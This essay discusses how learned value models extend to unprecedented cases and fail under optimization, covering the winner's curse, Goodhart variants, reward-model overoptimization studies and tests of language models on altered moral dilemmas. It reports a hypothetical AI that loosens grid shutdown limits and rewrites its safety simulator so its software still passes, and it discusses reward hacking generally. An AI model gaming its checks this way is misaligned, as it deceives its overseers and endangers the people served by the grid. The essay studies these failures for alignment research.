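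Alexander thinks moral theories follow the same pattern. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, he says, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean everyone singing hymns for ever. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then go to opposite ends of the map. His own intuitions draw on all the theories at once, so when the theories diverge, the conclusions of each seem awful to him.

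The essay's title refers to a milder statistical effect. Arm strength and grip strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. If two traits are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, someone four standard deviations above average on one will typically be 3.6 above average on the other, which is still extraordinary. Alexander doubts that this describes morality, since a believer wouldn't rank a universe of drugged rats second best. It doesn't describe the servant either, because engineers who build a contented mind with no control over its life have removed the link between contentment and control, leaving the servant at the top of the first scale and the bottom of the second.

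Alexander exaggerates how much people agree about familiar cases. People have long disagreed about abortion and eating meat, for example. On such questions, a learner's training cases contain conflicting answers, which is a separate problem from having too few cases. But the argument only requires a large area of agreement, and there clearly is one.

Armstrong's favourite example comes from the start of the American Civil War. The US constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had settled whether the president was allowed to prevent it, because the question had never come up. James Buchanan, the president when the first states left, and his successor, Abraham Lincoln, drew different conclusions from the same text and precedents. Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. Lincoln claimed war powers and stopped it.

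Buchanan and Lincoln agreed that secession was illegal, so a learner could have classified the act correctly and still not known what to do about it. The example also shows that an extension can go beyond the precedents without being random, because each president had reasons for his reading even though the precedents did not require it.

### What behaviour leaves open

The table assumes that the learner knows how much people value each life. A learner that only observes behaviour has a further difficulty, because what people do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

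Write R for a person's reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and p for the planner, the process that turns wants into actions. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner p | Reward R | Predicted choice | Which drink would be better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
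| Always picks the best option | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Always picks the worst option | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the reward | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea | Neither |

Watching her for another ten years would not help, since all three explanations predict tea every time. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. The second differs from the first only in reversing both the planner and the reward, which would add very little code to a program. Most people would say that she wants certain things and makes certain mistakes, but that explanation may well be longer than any of the three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes.

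The second explanation is easy to rule out, because nobody seriously thinks that people always choose what they like least. Less extreme versions are harder to dismiss. Someone who spends every evening scrolling through a phone may enjoy it or may want to break the habit, and a system designed to help them has to distinguish the two.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that a learner could treat the rest of people's behaviour as evidence of their values if it made some assumptions about how their statements relate to those values. The learner cannot get these assumptions from the behaviour itself. Even inferring that Ben picked up the anchovies by mistake requires assuming that his complaints about anchovies on other occasions are a guide to what he wants.

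### Disagreement among trained models

Underspecification also affects trained networks. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues pointed out that models differing only in their random seed, a number that sets things like a network's starting weights, can do equally well on familiar tests but behave differently elsewhere. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes the same problem in reward models, where good results on familiar inputs guarantee little about results on unfamiliar ones.

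Some disagreement between reward models is harmless. A common way to train one is to show it pairs of answers, where people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, and minimise

L = −log σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻))

Here R is the model's score, and σ turns any number into a probability. This formula constrains only the differences between scores (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Adding 100 to every score changes neither the loss nor the model's preferences.

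*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tests whether such shifts explain the disagreement. The researchers attached ten scoring units to the same copy of Google's small language model Gemma 2B and trained them all on one set of human preferences. The ten gave different scores to identical answers, and the differences were too irregular to come from each unit adding its own constant. Because the units shared nearly all of their network, ten separately built models might disagree even more.

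*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten published reward models on cases where they disagree strongly. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills, rewritten to make them less familiar, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. The reward models scored the answers. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers picked the ten cases where the two differed most about which answer was better, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each case. The top reward model agreed with Claude in 91.6 per cent of its cases and the bottom one in 24.9 per cent. The bottom model had done much better on RewardBench 2, a standard test with a fixed set of questions.

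These percentages average almost exactly 50 across the ten models, as one would expect if nearly every selected case paired two models with opposite preferences, so they don't measure ordinary accuracy. The judge was also a language model, and the ten reward models differed in training data and design, so underspecification is only part of the explanation. Still, the experiment shows that widely used reward models can differ sharply on cases that a standard test doesn't include.

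Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues reviewed research on reward models for reasoning tasks and concluded that many still generalise unreliably when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes. The problem is worse in models that output only a score than in those that write a critique first.

Agreement can also be misleading. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks that lacked some necessary detail. For each task from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the researchers sampled ten programs. All ten behaved identically on between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. The programs often implemented the wrong reading of the task. So if a value model gave the same answer about the servant ten times, that would be little evidence that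 the human data supported the answer.

All these experiments used computer programs or answers to questions, where a judge can usually tell which of two versions is better. The experiments show that trained models can fill gaps in their data differently, but they do not measure how large the gaps are for moral questions.

### Might one extension stand out?

Models that fit the data equally well can differ in plausibility. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan imagines someone who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Everything the person has done so far fits this description, but no sensible learner would adopt it. Armstrong would ignore such sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour gave some hint of one. He notes that they make a model more complicated, that no other human values work like this, and that people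 would reject such a reversal if asked.

Preferring simpler models rules out the blockchain and counts against the contrived model that switches from control to contentment at 5. It doesn't help choose between the four models in the table, since each is a single short formula. If anything, it favours the two that use only one feature, but that is no reason to think the servant's life is excellent or worthless.

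The simplest extension can also be the wrong one. In CoinRun, a computer game, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and kept running right. Armstrong describes an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its data is to make more such videos. He believes the intended goal, for real people to be happy, would rank fairly close behind, and far ahead of goals about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he has not proved this.

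Knowledge of the world can narrow the options further. Armstrong's team worked with images of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve in each digit would also be enough to sort the images. If the learner then sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can work out that the top and bottom digits are the features that can vary separately. Similarly, a learner told that engineers can build contented minds with no control over their lives would learn that contentment can exist without control, but not which of them matters.

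A learner that already has human concepts might do better. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person may be avoiding laptops, or keeping liquids away from things that water would damage. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model, descriptions of what the person did and of ordinary movements in the same scene, and asked what intention would explain the difference. GPT-4o then used that intention to match new objects to familiar ones. Suppose a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A program that compares appearances may match the paintbrush to a dish scrubber, and one that compares words may match it to a toothbrush. Given the intention "pack art supplies", GPT-4o matches it to modelling clay. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this method did better than matching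 by appearance or by words.

But "set aside painting supplies" also explains why someone would pick up a paintbrush, and it leaves out the clay. GPT-4o has to choose between the two intentions based on what people usually want. Its choice can be correct because the person had one of them and could say which. No one has yet formed an intention about digital servants for GPT-4o to identify.

Pretraining is a broader version of the same idea. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI systems may acquire fairly human concepts because their early training consists largely of human writing. If so, a chatbot's value model would start with concepts such as dignity, exploitation and consent, which already exclude many of the formulas that fit its ratings.

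However, having human concepts may not be enough to extend them to new cases. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* disputes the hope that a system could learn these concepts from factual questions alone, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and leave the value judgments to people. This approach might fail for the lossy brain emulation. Whether the original person survived sounds like a factual question, but the answer depends partly on what people care about in survival.

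So the reply also needs the premise that people would endorse the extension that simplicity or pretraining favours. In science, experiments can test this kind of premise, because a simple theory that extends badly eventually makes a false prediction. *Value generalisation 2* points out that values have no comparable ground truth. A learner could predict everything the servant will ever do and still have no evidence about whether the servant's life is good.

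A rough match between an AI's concepts and ours may often be enough. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that has "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from our concept of honesty. It could still behave honestly enough in every case that matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can. He adds that the match needs to be closer in cases that are both borderline and very important. One of his examples is manipulation by AI systems much more capable than we are, because we might have to rely on those systems to extend the concept of manipulation to cases we can't understand.

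### A wrong answer or no answer

The robot that learns to avoid laptops does so because of an accident of training, and in that sense the rule it learned is arbitrary. The rule is also mistaken, because the person was protecting electronics from liquid. The robot could have found this out by asking, or by watching what the person did with a cup near a camera.

Other verdicts may be arbitrary because people have no settled value for the model to learn. Armstrong's example is how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. He thinks the exchange rate is undefined for people who have never tried to work it out, and that several answers are possible. A model that gives a precise figure is adding a value these people don't have rather than misreading one they do.

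Even then, some answers are worse than others. Armstrong expects that most of the exchange rates people might settle on would leave a world with both art and living people. He argues in *Value generalisation theory of change* that there may be no single best way to extend an idea such as uncoerced human feedback to strange situations, but that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. Similarly, people might never agree on whether the servant's life deserves a 3 or a 5, but still reject some scores outright.

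Carlsmith argues that there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to experiments on pigs, but people can still care which way is used because one way of reasoning is their own. They may not be able to describe how they reason, and different people may reason differently. A learner could therefore be wrong about how a particular group would extend its values, even if no extension is correct for everyone.

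The remedy depends on whether people already have an answer for the new case. If they do, more varied training cases or a well-chosen question may uncover it, but if they don't, more data about their past choices can't supply one. A researcher who saw only the four scores for the servant, 10, 0, 5 and 0, could not tell whether people already had an answer.

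## What goes wrong when such a model is optimized hard?

If a learner gives the contented servant the wrong score, the error does no harm until an AI system acts on it. The system's scores then affect which situations come about. If the system searches for the highest score, it is likely to bring about whatever its value model overrates most.

Underrating a situation usually does less harm than overrating it, because people may miss an opportunity but don't have to live with a disaster. Armstrong's post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* proposed, as an axiom, that an AI should start by treating morally ambiguous situations as bad. A commenter thought this followed from the difference between the two errors, since a system that rates a possible world far too highly will create it, while one that rates it far too low will only fail to create it. Armstrong agreed when someone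 asked again four years later. There are exceptions, because underrating the only option that would prevent a disaster lets the disaster happen.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a system chooses among options that are all equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the option with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. On average, its score is too high by about 1.5 with 10 options, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

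If the options differ in quality, the search picks up real quality along with the error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overrating of the best-scoring of K candidates, when the test data are fresh:

overrating = (1 − h²)·σ·κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. If real differences and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 above average. Half of that is error, but the search was still worthwhile because the other half makes the winner 2.3 better than a typical option. A wider search would find a better option still.

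This changes if the model is much less accurate on some options than on others. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 options are familiar, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other ten are unprecedented, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3. If all 1,000 are equally good, one of the ten unprecedented options will score highest about 97 per cent of the time. If those ten are all 2 points worse than the familiar ones, one of them will still score highest about 70 per cent of the time. This happens even if the model has no bias towards unfamiliar options, as long as it is less accurate on them.

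*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a smaller example, in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of its true quality and an irrelevant feature. The third answer is rare and has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
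| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score tracks quality well over the model's ordinary output, with a correlation of 0.88. Suppose a system draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A single draw has an average quality of 0.74. Four draws raise the average to 0.84, because the batch usually includes the first answer, which scores higher than the second. With 20 draws the average falls to 0.73, because the third answer appears in one in three batches and is kept whenever it appears. With 100 draws the average is 0.47.

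### Dividing ten units

In the running example, an agent can create the badly scored case rather than wait for it to arise. Suppose the agent designs digital minds and has 10 units to divide between contentment and control, and people actually care about the lower of the two. If the agent's value model counts only contentment, the agent will choose (10, 0), the contented servant. The model scores this design at 10, but it is worth 0 to people. An equal division, (5, 5), would have been worth 5.

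If an agent started from (2, 8) and moved one unit at a time, contentment and the design's worth would both rise from 2 to 5 at first. Each further unit would add 1 to the score but subtract 1 from the worth.

A model that averages the two features gives every division a score of 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer (5, 5) to (10, 0). If the learner had put 51 per cent of the weight on contentment instead of 50, (10, 0) would score 5.1 and (5, 5) would score 5.0, and a maximizer would choose the extreme case, the servant. The learner could not have detected the error from the four familiar lives.

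The nearest-neighbour rule does no better. Life D is the nearest familiar case to every possible division, so they all score 4, and the agent has no incentive to move towards or away from the servant.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Researchers discuss these problems under the name Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In its usual modern form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

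Regressional failure is the winner's curse. Any inexact measure contains some noise, so choosing options with high scores also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. It occurs even in familiar situations, and it gets worse where novelty makes the errors larger.

In extremal failure, the search moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. If people always cared about the lower of contentment and control, a learner that counted only contentment was wrong from the start, but the mistake would not show up in familiar lives. The other cause is a change in the relationship itself. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Perhaps contentment is a fair measure of how well an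 ordinary life goes, but something else matters for minds designed to be contented. If values are context-bound, such changes should be common, because each kind of situation has its own response. Novelty aggravates extremal failure more directly than it does the other three types.

Causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to track. A teacher who alters students' grades, for example, doesn't add to what they know. In ordinary circumstances, people's contentment and control over their lives may rise together because both depend on things like good health and a secure income. If an engineer sets a mind's contentment directly, its control over its life need not rise. New technology makes this failure more likely by allowing interventions that were impossible when people formed their judgments.

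Adversarial failure occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure being optimized. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, if regulators approved digital minds based on their contentment, a company could design minds that reported bliss whatever their condition, and regulators with no experience of such minds might not notice.

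### What experiments have measured

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap grows in language models. Collecting enough ratings from people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgment. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model for a small reward model's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

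They measured optimization pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the language model's answers have moved from the ones it originally gave. One method of optimization was best-of-n, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each:

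Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α governs the initial improvement and β governs the later decline. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. If the formulas still hold beyond these zero points, people would do better there with no optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

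Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Using a larger language model barely changed where the peak fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, because normally distributed noise would only have slowed the improvement. They suggest that a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

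The gold model had a definite preference between any two answers, including strange ones, but people may not. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, which leaves the value model implicit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

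More recent work has asked how much pressure a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the expected improvement, Δ, in a simplified model:

Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the largest KL divergence that the designer allows, M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the data, and σ is the spread in the true quality of answers. p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a rough measure of how well the data carry over between prompts. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization pressure cannot raise the limit, no matter how the designer trains the reward model.

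The limit rises very slowly with more data. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 90 billion would raise it by only about 40 per cent. This was tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

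If nothing people have judged bears on an unprecedented situation, p is zero and so is the limit in the formula, so no amount of optimization brings any expected improvement. This probably overstates the problem, because the simplified model treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of every other, and so rules out learning from similar ones.

Developers can also collect new human judgments as the system's behaviour changes, and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this slows overoptimization but that each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had derived a similar result from their formula, assuming that α and β stay constant. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd·log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. In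 an unprecedented situation, the people giving new ratings may also have no settled judgment to report.

### Accurate models that choose badly

High accuracy on existing data doesn't protect a model from these failures. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) illustrates this with a treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, then collapses just before the maximum. Suppose the benefit reaches 1 at 99 per cent of the maximum dose and drops to 0 at the maximum. A researcher with unlimited data on doses throughout the range fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is only about 0.06. But because the line keeps rising, the researcher would use it to choose the maximum dose, which has a predicted benefit of 0.995 and a true benefit of 0.

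More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the line already fits as well as a line can. A second line, fitted to separate data to check the first, would lead to the same recommendation and predict the same benefit. The average error is small because the error is concentrated in 1 per cent of cases, but those are the cases the optimizer selects.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, in line with the 22 to 75 per cent in published research on such programmes. They also surveyed papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized decisions with a fitted model, and found that 53 of 55 relied on this kind of evaluation. The simulation doesn't show that real programmes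 fail, and researchers who had published some of the original estimates have since found gains with a sounder method.

Counting how many refugees later found work can show that an estimate was inflated, but there may be no similar way to check an estimate of what the digital servant's life is worth.

### How much a safe score has to contain

Designers can usually correct a faulty score once they have seen the fault, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a capable enough system can exploit too many faults for this to work. They describe an AI that writes software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the AI loosens the limits and then rewrites the simulator so that the software still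 passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but the AI could find others.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns objectives that score only outcomes, not how an agent achieves them. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the whole world. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. Under certain assumptions, they prove that a score can keep a highly capable agent above the threshold only if it contains at least D/a bits of information about what the designer wants. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried.

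Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the designer wants at least an even chance of getting a safe one. D is then about 4 bits. If the agent could attain any particular outcome only one time in a million, the score would need about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the software agent might take terabytes, and that a safe score would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most proved unattainable. These are informal estimates and don't come from the theorem.

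The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, a limitation Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same value throughout each group and no connection between groups. This resembles an extreme form of context-bound values. Real human responses are more connected, since people who hate to see dogs suffer usually feel something for unfamiliar animals too. A designer has less to specify separately when responses are more connected.

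### Failure without a true value

So far, we have assumed that there is a correct value from which the score can differ. In the running example, we stipulated that this value was the lower of contentment and control. If people have no settled value for the servant, it is unclear what it would mean for a score of 10 to be too high.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner uses the name Absolute Goodhart for the usual view that people have one fixed set of true values and that optimizing any slightly different set ends badly. Steiner objects that people are physical systems, and that inferring what they want requires choosing how to model them. Even complete knowledge of someone's brain could leave several acceptable models, each implying different preferences.

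Steiner's alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares inferred values only with one another. For example, the four models of a good life all score the equal division, (5, 5), at 5, but they score the servant at 10, 0, 5 and 0. A system that moves from the equal division to the servant moves from an outcome where the scores match to one where they conflict. An observer can see this without knowing which model, if any, is right.

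Steiner also counts it as a failure if an AI models people in a way they would object to, settles conflicts between models in a way people dislike, or pushes the world to a point where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner thinks human preferences break down in the strange situations where models of human values conflict, though some readers might hope to find a wonderful future there.

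In simple cases, the two pictures lead to the same conclusion. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. Any reasonable model of the trainers would represent them as wanting a clean pool.

Relative Goodhart depends heavily on which models count as reasonable. Infinitely many contrived models fit the familiar lives, and if they all counted, they would conflict over nearly every new situation, however harmless. Steiner would choose which models count based on people's own preferences about how an AI should model them, and accepts that this is circular, since the AI has to infer those preferences too. A commenter objected that sometimes every available option is unlike the past, especially if AI systems are inventing new technology. In that case, conflict between models may count against every option.

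### Does the pressure have to be that high?

Carlsmith thinks that some discussions of AI alignment demand too much of the concepts an AI uses. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't even build an AI to maximize the number of paperclips, because it would make borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and they did not. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to hold up under the optimization pressure that a particular AI will actually put on it. That pressure should be lower if the AI isn't trying to maximize the concept. For example, an AI could keep its conduct honest without trying to be as honest as possible.

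Good evidence supports part of this reply. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimization improved the gold score up to the peak. Marklund and colleagues prove that even with very little information about what the designer wants, some combination of score and level of pressure does better than an uninformed agent. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Ordinary selection error also grows slowly, from 3.2 with 1,000 options to 4.9 with a million.

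But stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is. Gao and colleagues could locate it because they had the gold score. For digital minds there is no gold score, and the only score available, the model's own, may keep rising long after the peak. Goldilocks' Law doesn't help, because it states only that a suitable score and level of pressure exist, without giving a method for finding them.

Limiting how much an agent can change in each decision may also fail to limit how much it changes in total. An agent that can shift only one unit at a time between control and contentment will still get from an equal division to the servant's in five steps.

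It isn't always enough to stop maximizing the concept, either. Suppose a company requires its AI to design minds with a contentment of at least 4, and otherwise to make them as cheaply as possible. If control costs anything, the AI will choose (4, 0), a contentment of 4 and a control of 0, which is worth nothing to people who care about the lower of the two. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem, which is that an AI forbidden to do one thing can look for the nearest alternative that the rule doesn't cover.

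Carlsmith also suggests that borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer is alive, but whatever makes the question hard probably also makes the pattern less important to them. This seems right for many edge cases, but less so for the servant. The servant is a borderline case of slavery because it is willing, which may also make its situation less bad. But engineers could copy it a billion times, so a small mistake about each copy could add up to an enormous one.

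### Acting from values instead of scores

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, attributes the danger to a common agent design rather than to planning itself. In this design, one part of an AI proposes plans and another part grades them. The first part succeeds whenever it gets a high grade, even if the plan fools the grader, so the designers need a grader that no plan can fool. In a comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner calls this a ridiculously hard problem that designers create for themselves by having the AI optimize a grader's output. An agent that itself valued diamonds, for example, would have no reason to trick its own judgment of what a diamond is, since the trick wouldn't produce any diamonds.

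When someone cares about a friend, the feeling seems to influence which actions they consider, and most bizarre actions never occur to them. They don't search through every possible action for the one that would trigger the strongest feeling of friendship. If human values are context-bound, an agent that chose actions the way people do might gain some of the same safety.

Turner's proposal removes one reason for an AI to look for strange cases, the wish to deceive its grader. But an agent that sincerely values contentment can arrive at the contented servant without deceiving anyone, because it will consider the servant an excellent idea. Its designers may think it has exploited a loophole, but the agent can't tell that from its own values.

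It is also unclear how developers would give an agent such values without optimizing a score at some stage. The 2024 work on direct alignment found overoptimization even in methods that have no separate reward model. Removing the grader from the finished system therefore doesn't show how well training instilled the intended values. This finding doesn't refute Turner, who is concerned with how an agent plans after training, because the optimization happened during training.

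Armstrong responds to such hopes by arguing that a capable optimizer will seek out unusual situations. It searches the edges of its goals for better ways to achieve them, and unusual situations allow very high scores. They are also where the score is most likely to misrepresent what people wanted. The example with ten unprecedented options among 1,000 supports this, because one of those ten, whose scores were the least reliable, won nearly every time.

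The claim applies fully to a system that maximizes a score over a wide range of options. An agent of Turner's kind might consider far fewer options, and if it rarely thought of strange plans, its errors about them would rarely matter. But people would want a highly capable agent partly because it could think of plans they couldn't. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. tested systems that chose or learned answers according to a score, so their curves can't show how much safer Turner's design would be.

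Some of the pressure may come from companies rather than the AI. A company that wanted cheap, cheerful and obedient workers could end up building the digital servant through years of ordinary product development, by keeping whichever version its customers liked best.

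## What do language models do in moral situations unlike their training?

Language models already answer moral questions and make decisions on people's behalf, so researchers can test what they do in unfamiliar situations. Most of these tests use situations that are new to the model but easy for people to judge, because researchers have to know the right verdict to mark a model's answer wrong. These situations differ from the training cases, but they are not unprecedented. Questions about digital minds are closer to unprecedented, but it is much harder to say which answers are mistakes.

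### Familiar dilemmas with a changed fact

In a puzzle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. Many people fail to realise that the surgeon is his mother. Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang changed the puzzle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, and gave it to several commercial language models. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system that led the research, some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. The study, *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025.

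The researchers also altered a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the new version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

In both tests, the models defaulted to the nearest famous case and gave its usual answer, although the fact that supported that answer had changed. Neither test was unprecedented, since anyone who reads the new version carefully can answer it. The models also erred more in reading than in values. If asked, they would presumably have answered that doctors have no reason to overrule parents who consent, but they missed that these parents had consented.

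The same problem could arise with a digital servant that resembled the house elves of fiction in every way except that it had once asked to leave. A model trained on a lot of writing about house elves might give the usual answer about willing servants without accounting for the request.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared how models and people respond to this kind of change. It took 30 moral scenarios on which language models had closely matched human ratings in earlier research, and changed a few words in them. People rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. The models again defaulted to the nearest familiar case, in scenarios that were different from it but not unprecedented. The four models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo,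 GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, are well behind the current frontier.

A model's answer to a moral dilemma can depend on whether the prompt names the dilemma or describes it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push someone into its path. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini endorsed pushing in 2 per cent of its answers when the prompt named the dilemma, and in 71 per cent when the prompt described it. For o3, the figure rose from 5 to 43 per cent. In the milder version, where the choice is whether to pull a lever, GPT-4o's endorsement of pulling it rose from 14 to 100 per cent.

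Refusals explain part of the difference. GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to the original lever prompt 69 per cent of the time, and the reasoning models often refused the original footbridge prompt. The models may have treated the famous name as a sign of a controversial topic and responded cautiously, which would be another kind of nearest-case default. Because these dilemmas are so well known, the test measures how models classify a question and gives little evidence of how they behave in new situations.

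### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the medical puzzles on 2026 models. The closest test is *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026), which gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three simulated jobs. Each job led to a yes-or-no decision in which either choice was defensible.

In one job, the model welcomes new customers to a financial service. It is instructed to send people a link to the privacy policy, but a customer clearly wants a direct answer about their data. Other versions of the scenario added facts that settled the matter. In one, the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online, so everyone involved wanted the model to send the link. In another, the customer cited the law that authorised a direct answer.

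Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the direct answer when the matter was unsettled. In the settled versions, it chose the option everyone wanted about 72 per cent of the time. Its usual choice suggests that all its mistakes came in the versions where everyone wanted the link. If so, it still gave the direct answer in about 57 per cent of those runs. As in the transfusion case, the model stuck to an answer after the reason for it no longer applied. But this job was invented for the experiment, so the model was repeating its own habit and not a famous verdict.

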